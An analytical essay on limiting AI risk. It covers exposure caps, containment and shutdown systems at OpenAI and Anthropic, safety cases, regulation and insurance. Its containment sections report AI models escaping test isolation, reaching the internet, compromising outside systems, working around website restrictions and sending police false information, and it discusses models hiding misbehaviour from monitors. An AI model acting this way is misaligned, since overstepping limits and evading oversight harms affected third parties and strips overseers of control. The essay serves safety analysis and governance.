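Deciding what to prove is still difficult even when proofs take little effort to produce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often don't mean what the person intended. A proof based on a mistranslation can give false assurance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robotics, where simple, stable rules such as speed limits and boundaries are much easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

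A proof can succeed because the specification is too weak. *Containment Verification* (2026) concerns proofs about the software that controls what an AI agent can do. These proofs hold however the agent behaves. In one test, the proof passed every check even though nothing was monitoring the actions it was meant to cover. The paper proposes an extra check to detect such empty proofs.

An extra check wouldn't reveal that a precise rule leaves something out. "The money reaches the party that the invoice names" is about as clear as a specification can be, and a prover might one day show that the payment agent never breaks it. But if a fraudster forges an invoice that names him as the payee, the agent can pay him and still comply with the rule.

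## How can possible harm be limited whatever the failure probability is?

If no payment can exceed $500, a forged invoice that fools the payment agent costs the firm at most $500. The firm can set this exposure limit without estimating the failure probability, *p*, or proving anything about the agent.

### The arithmetic

Before people check their work, a group of agents can lose at most

maximum loss = cap per action × actions before review × number of copies.

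Suppose 1,000 firms each run a copy of the payment agent, with a cap of $500 on each payment. After every 20 payments, each copy stops until a bookkeeper has checked them. Together the copies make 20,000 payments per review cycle, so they can lose at most $10 million.

The expected losses below assume that every misdirected payment is for the full $500 and that nobody recovers the money.

| Failure probability per payment | Expected loss per review cycle | Maximum loss per review cycle |
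|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | $10 | $10 million |
| 10^-3 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

If testers estimated *p* at 10^-6 and the true value was 1,000 times higher, the firms would lose an average of $10,000 per cycle instead of $10. The maximum loss would stay the same, even if a shared fault made all the copies fail together.

The maximum helps check whether people could absorb the worst-case loss. Each firm can lose up to $10,000 per review cycle, but an insurer that covered all 1,000 firms would need to be able to pay $10 million. The maximum is not a forecast, since with *p* at 10^-6, about 98% of cycles would pass without any loss.

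The cap also has to cover every kind of loss. If a supplier stops deliveries because its payment went astray, the firm may lose far more than $500. For agents that do other work, the cap might count deleted files or sent emails instead of dollars.

### What each mechanism reduces

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which lowers *p* by making harmful actions less likely, from security measures, which lower exposure by limiting what a model can access or affect. Developers and users can lower exposure in several ways.

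| Mechanism | What it reduces | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Loss per action | The agent can pay bills but can't open the payroll system |
| Spending limit | Loss per action | No payment can exceed $500 |
| Rate limit | Actions before review | The agent stops after 20 payments |
| Isolation from networks | Loss per action, and spread between copies | The agent can reach the bank but no other system |
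| Reversible actions | Loss per action | The bank can recall a payment |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Completed actions before review | Payments to new suppliers wait 24 hours |
| Staged release | Number of copies | Ten firms get an upgrade before the rest |
| Fast shutdown | Actions before review | One command stops every copy |
| Withholding a capability | Number of harmful actions available | The agent can't make foreign payments at all |

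A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the pending actions. If reviewers catch 95% of wrong payments during the 24-hour wait, the expected loss falls by 95%. The maximum loss is still $10 million, because they could miss all of them. But even a short delay can help a lot when an action is irreversible. The trading bot that gave away $441,000 in cryptocurrency sent it in one transfer, and a day's wait would have given its owner a chance to cancel it.

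Staged release limits the damage while a fault is still unknown. Suppose an upgrade has raised *p* to 10^-3. If ten firms get it first, they can lose at most $100,000 per review cycle, and after ten cycles there is an 86% chance that at least one payment has been misdirected. The average total loss by then is $1,000, compared with $100,000 if all 1,000 firms had upgraded at once. The formula for future clean uses gives a rough guide to how fast to expand the release. Staging offers little protection against a fault triggered by a particular date, or one that attackers start to exploit only when the agent has become popular.

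Developers can also withhold a whole model. In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a model removes the risk from public use, but the model can still cause harm inside the company.

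### Containment at OpenAI

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in testing or training. In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

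OpenAI then strengthened its isolation, aiming to ensure that no single breach could give a model unauthorised internet access. On September 20, a research model still gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

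OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In November it described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers them in detail. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

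OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research jobs, described in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Model output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

At a million payments a day, the payment agents make about 400 payments in the 35 seconds it takes to stop the job, which could lose up to $200,000 with a $500 cap on each payment. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. If detection and acknowledgement took 18 minutes, as they did in September, the agents would make almost 13,000 payments before they stopped and could lose about $6.5 million. Another two and a half hours could add as much as $52 million to the loss. Once the stop works reliably, faster detection reduces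 the possible loss much more than a faster stop.

### Containment at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a limit meant to contain its models during cybersecurity tests was missing. Several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

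In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, and had submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In one case, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), it sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

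Anthropic nevertheless suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. Сизов also reports the company's explanation that alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. In other words, Anthropic could not yet make *p* low enough, so it limited what a failure could affect.

Anthropic has also built an automatic detector for attempts to escape a test environment (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). When the detector recognises an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This limits the number of harmful actions before review to zero, but only for attempts that the detector recognises.

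### Limits are loosest where models are most useful

A model in training is easier to isolate than one that people use for work. When OpenAI moves a model from research to internal use, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. The company then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, automated filters and monitoring. It also expects staff who use its coding agent to run an automatic check that sends potentially dangerous operations back to them for a decision.

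After public release, a model has far more users, and some of them deliberately try to cause harm. OpenAI lets only people it has vetted use its most sensitive capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences. For everything else, safety depends more on how often the model misbehaves, which again requires estimating a small *p*.

### Does a limit really need no estimate?

A firm can set a $500 cap without knowing *p*, but it does need to know how likely the cap is to hold. Suppose the cap fails on a share *f* of misdirected payments, and a payment that gets past it empties the firm's main account of $200,000. The average loss from a misdirected payment is then

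(1 − *f*) × $500 + *f* × $200,000.

The average loss is about $700 if the cap fails once in 1,000 times and about $2,500 if it fails once in 100 times. When *f* exceeds about one in 400, most of the average loss comes from failures of the cap.

Limits therefore still require an estimate, but of *f* instead of *p*. Estimating *f* is often easier, since testers can trigger a limit on purpose. If they attempt 3,000 payments above $500 and the bank blocks every one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on *f* of 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below one in a billion would take three billion payments without a failure.

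Those 3,000 attempts cover only the kinds of overpayment that the testers tried. They may be enough for an ordinary payment agent, which has no access to the bank software that enforces the cap. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can find its own way past a barrier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, the failure that people fear may be that it breaks the limit, so *f* could be close to one in the cases that matter.

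OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own containment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These attacks give far better evidence about that containment than ordinary use does, although a stronger model may later succeed where today's models failed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write a structured, evidence-based safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

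A second barrier, like a second argument for safety, helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts, but a model that gets past one has a 50% chance of getting past the other, both fail once in 200 attempts. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent. People again have to estimate whether the layers are independent against a skilled attacker.

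Estimates can also determine which limits apply. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might reach the top level of the company's cyber capability scale. A developer that uses strong limits only above a threshold will use weak ones on any model whose capabilities it underestimates. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the July breach, and OpenAI had not yet given any model the top rating. The company now applies its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related work as well as to Astra.

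### Harms without a natural cap

The formula for the maximum loss works only if someone controls all three of its terms. Once a chatbot has given a user working instructions for a weapon, the user can copy them to any number of people, and no rate limit or shutdown will retrieve them. Developers can only act beforehand, by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model or by filtering its answers. Filters make a leak less likely but no less harmful. If a filter blocks 99.99% of a million attempts, about 100 still succeed, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

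Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or spending limits, on as many machines as they can afford. The developer's shutdown command doesn't reach those machines. Staged release doesn't help either once the weights are public, because the developer can't return to an earlier stage.

Things that spread by themselves have no fixed number of copies. Suppose an AI agent releases a malicious program, and each infected machine infects *R* others on average. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches an average of

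1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

machines in total. That is 2 machines when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 2, the average total after 20 rounds is about two million, and it keeps growing until the program runs out of vulnerable machines. Cutting *R* from 2 to 1.5 reduces the total after 20 rounds to about 10,000, but the outbreak still grows. A measure that slows the spread gives people time to respond, but it limits the total only if it brings *R* below 1.

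Others can still reduce the damage from these harms. For example, DNA synthesis companies can refuse dangerous orders, and hospitals can keep backups that malware can't reach. But the AI developer can't guarantee a maximum loss through its own controls, so it must either withhold the capability or rely on an estimate that *p* is low enough.

### When small limits add up

Even with a $500 cap, 1,000 firms using the same agent can lose $10 million in one review cycle, and 50,000 firms can lose $500 million. No single firm would notice anything unusual about its own limit. The total also grows if reviewers keep missing the problem. An agent that overpaid every bill by $20 would stay far below the cap on most bills, but at a million payments a day it would lose $20 million a day.

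One remedy is to limit payments across all firms combined. For example, the bank could freeze all the agents' payments to new suppliers once they total $1 million in an hour. This would cap hourly losses to new suppliers at $1 million, however many firms used the agent. But every firm would then depend on one control, and the freeze could block thousands of legitimate payments during a busy hour at the end of the month. The limit would not prevent overpayments to existing suppliers.

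A limit on one system can also move activity to another, much as a leverage ratio can push banks towards business that it doesn't count. OpenAI restricted Astra in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation of OpenAI's chips to Astra models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. Total use of the chips barely changed. The risk may still have fallen, since OpenAI considered Astra its greatest cyber danger, but by less than the cut in Astra's allocation would suggest.

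### What a limit costs, and how large it should be

Limits also prevent useful work. OpenAI reported that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in some training. Monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Isolation may also make tests less informative about a model's behaviour after release, because a model that can't reach the live internet during an evaluation doesn't face the real websites it will encounter in use.

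Firms face the same trade-off with the payment agent, and an estimate of *p* can help them choose the cap. Suppose a firm could survive a loss of $60,000 but not much more. If the agent makes 20 payments before each review, the cap can't exceed $3,000, whatever *p* is.

The firm then has to decide whether to raise its cap from $500 to $3,000. Suppose a quarter of its bills fall between those amounts and paying one by hand costs $4 in staff time, so the higher cap would save an average of $1 per bill. It would add at most $3,000 × *p* per bill in expected losses, so it is worthwhile if *p* is below one in 3,000. By the rule of three, 9,000 realistic test payments without a failure would establish that with 95% confidence. The firm doesn't need to know whether *p* is one in a million or one in a billion, because it would raise the cap in both cases.

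If the tests were misleading and *p* was really one in 1,000, the higher cap would cost the firm up to $3 per bill to save $1, but the firm could still lose no more than $60,000 before the next review. It could also raise the cap to $6,000 and review the payments after every 10, which would keep the maximum the same but take more of the bookkeeper's time.

Raising its cap to $3,000 would be a sensible choice for each firm. But if all 1,000 firms did so, the maximum loss for a bank or insurer that had to cover them all would rise from $10 million to $60 million.

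## Do regulators, AI developers and insurers rely on estimates or on limits?

Most rely on both estimates and limits. Aviation and nuclear regulators have combined them for decades, and AI lawmakers and developers have begun to copy parts of their approach.

### Aircraft and reactors

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance for the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The target comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, giving each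 a limit of one per billion hours.

Nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing, so regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability. Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will fail once in 10^12 hours, the aircraft must still be able to land without it. For software errors, regulators require developers to follow strict procedures for writing and testing the code, rather than to provide a failure probability.

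The single-failure rule still depends on a judgement about which failures would be catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that could push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Boeing rated a malfunction of this system as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds, so the rule didn't apply. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

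Nuclear engineers protect reactors with successive barriers, an approach they call defence in depth. Metal cladding surrounds the fuel, a sealed cooling system surrounds the cladding, and a containment building surrounds both. Regulators pair these barriers with probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the chains of events that could melt the core, multiply the probabilities along each chain and add up the results.

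American regulators published the first full assessment of this kind in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers later concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, but it also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. In 1979 an accident of the kind it had emphasized, involving a stuck valve and a series of mistakes, melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. The containment building still kept in most of the radioactive material.

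American regulators now want both kinds of evidence before a plant owner changes a reactor's design. The owner must show that the change adds little to the chance of core damage, generally less than 10^-5 a year. The owner must also show that the change preserves defence in depth, so a calculation that the core will never melt isn't enough to justify removing the containment building.

Barriers can fail together, as they did at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami flooded equipment that several safety systems needed.

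### What AI law requires

Neither the European Union nor California sets a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can do so in words rather than numbers. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as a series of capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

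Developers must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer would accept a model that succeeds in up to 10% of simulated attacks, but its past tests have found only half of what its models could do. It might then set the limit at a measured success rate of 5%. The Code sets no minimum margin, so a developer with more confidence in its tests can choose a smaller one.

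California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the size of a catastrophe more precisely. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

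OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks together. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company defines these risks using the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. A developer can use these figures to decide which harms to consider, but not how likely a harm must be to count. A one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-ten chance of the same harm could both be "foreseeable and material".

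### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. The British nuclear rule, for example, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. A capability threshold sets what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better founded in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to compare with them directly.

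Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It estimates that 20 criminal groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. The added risk stays within the limit if the help raises each group's chance of success by no more than 0.05 percentage points. The developer finds the test score that corresponds to this much help and makes it the capability threshold. A model that scores higher needs safeguards. If the safeguards stop 19 of the 20 groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance of success by up to one percentage point without exceeding the limit.

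The threshold is practical because testers can measure the score, but it still depends on the estimate of 20 groups. If 200 groups tried, a model exactly at the threshold would add nearly ten percentage points to the yearly risk, and its test results would not show that the estimate was wrong.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But they warn that thresholds also reward low estimates, as VaR limits did at JPMorgan. They therefore want thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

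Developers mostly use capability thresholds. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating in any category.

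A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. OpenAI was already revising its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company correct a badly chosen threshold, but commercial pressure may also lead it to relax a good one.

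### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause an epidemic, by accident or deliberately, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year. They thought this would rise to 1.5% if language models matched a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fall back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders. Most didn't expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but tests in 2025 found that one already had.

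SaferAI, a French non-profit, divides a cyberattack into steps. Experts estimate how much a model with a given test score would improve an attacker's chances at each step, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range of possible yearly losses. This shows which judgement matters most, and researchers can replace guesses with data as they collect it. But for the result to be reliable, the steps still have to include the way a real attacker would succeed.

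Estimates vary far more for unprecedented events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with good records on other questions gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. If the threshold for a halt were 1%, the decision would depend on which group's estimate was used.

### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

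Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment as low for the models the company had on July 15, 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

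The report considers misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, unknown misalignment that would affect most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain situations. For each, it assesses how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. Most of the answers are phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 2%, the first would put the probability of a catastrophe that requires two independent unlikely events at 4%, and the second would put it at 0.04%.

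Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and monitoring finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if monitoring would catch the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if a skilled model could hide it 80% of the time.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that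 Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance to find problems that Anthropic had missed. The company also had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

METR has reached similar conclusions about the risk that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead relied on later evidence, which showed that the model couldn't do the work. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)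 accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires

The argument that a model is safe because it can't carry out a catastrophic plan holds only until a model can. A modest improvement at each step of the plan can be enough, as with the earlier 20-step attack, even if the model is no more likely to attempt the plan and the developer's safeguards stay the same. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow.

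Tests can also stop showing a model's limits. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR based this judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability no longer distinguish between strong models.

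Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become much more capable. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove. She wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies would have to keep some of it secret, but a reader who knew how a monitor performed could at least judge whether "likely to be mitigated" was fair.

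### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that the 1,000 firms can't lose more than $10 million in total between reviews. The smaller claims would be that the bank enforces the $500 cap, that every copy stops after 20 payments, and that there are no more than 1,000 copies. The 3,000 attempts to exceed the cap would be evidence for the first of these.

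OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" for training its most advanced models. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. In November 2026, OpenAI set out how this fits in as a model moves from research to use by staff and then the public. Before each move, a review covers both the model and its safeguards, and the company can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence isn't good enough.

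The arrangement resembles defence in depth. 日本時事新聞 describes four layers: alignment training, restrictions on what a model can reach, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring that lets people intervene. OpenAI states in its document that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Before a model leaves isolation, testers also check how easily people can monitor it, since misbehaviour is easier to catch when a model writes out its plans.

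A safety case can fail if its writers assume what they are supposed to prove. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. An official inquiry found that they had missed the danger that caused the fire, largely because the people involved already believed that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's reviewers face a similar temptation, since they work for the company that wants to use the model. The board's safety committee, which oversees the process, is also part of the company.

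### What insurers do when they can't price a tail

Insurers normally set premiums by estimating how often customers will claim. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use the payment agent. Each firm has a 0.1% chance a year of losing $200,000, so claims average $200,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that claims exceed $1 million in a year is only about 0.06%. If all the losses come from one shared fault, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $200 million.

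The insurer can't learn the chance of the shared fault from a few years without one, but it can limit what it would have to pay. A limit of $50,000 per policy would cut the maximum to $50 million, provided each firm could claim only once. An annual cap on each firm's total claims would limit what the insurer pays for repeated failures. Neither stops 1,000 firms from claiming on the same day, so the insurer might sell fewer policies, pay another insurer to take part of the risk, or exclude AI altogether.

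In November 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking approval from American regulators for policies that exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lloyd's of London had already required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from specialist cyber policies. Like AI failures, these attacks threaten many customers at once.

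Some insurers still cover AI. Munich Re sells a policy that pays out if an AI system performs worse than agreed. Its analysts can price the risk of ordinary errors by testing the system, but not the risk of a fault that would hit every customer at once.

### A cap on liability doesn't cap the harm

The clearest example of a liability cap comes from nuclear power. In the 1950s American insurers wouldn't provide enough cover for a major reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government the rest.

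The nuclear industry now pays for accidents instead of the government. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider compensation above that amount, but the law doesn't guarantee that victims will get it.

In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima would cost about ¥13.5 trillion (about $120 billion). If an American accident did that much damage, owners and insurers would pay about $16 billion. Victims would bear the other $104 billion, or taxpayers would if Congress stepped in. By contrast, the payment agent's $500 account reduces the amount that anyone can lose.

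A liability cap can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a safety measure would halve a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $120 billion accident. It would save an average of $600,000 a year, but only $80,000 of that would go to the owners and insurers who pay under the Act. If the measure cost $200,000 a year, it would be worth buying for society but not for them. Owners still have other reasons to be careful, since an accident would also destroy the owner's reactor, and they have a reason to watch one another because they share the bill.

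Even when no law caps a company's liability, its assets and insurance limit how much it can pay. If an AI developer with $5 billion in assets and insurance caused $50 billion of harm, a court could order it to pay the full amount, but bankruptcy would leave most of the victims' losses unpaid.
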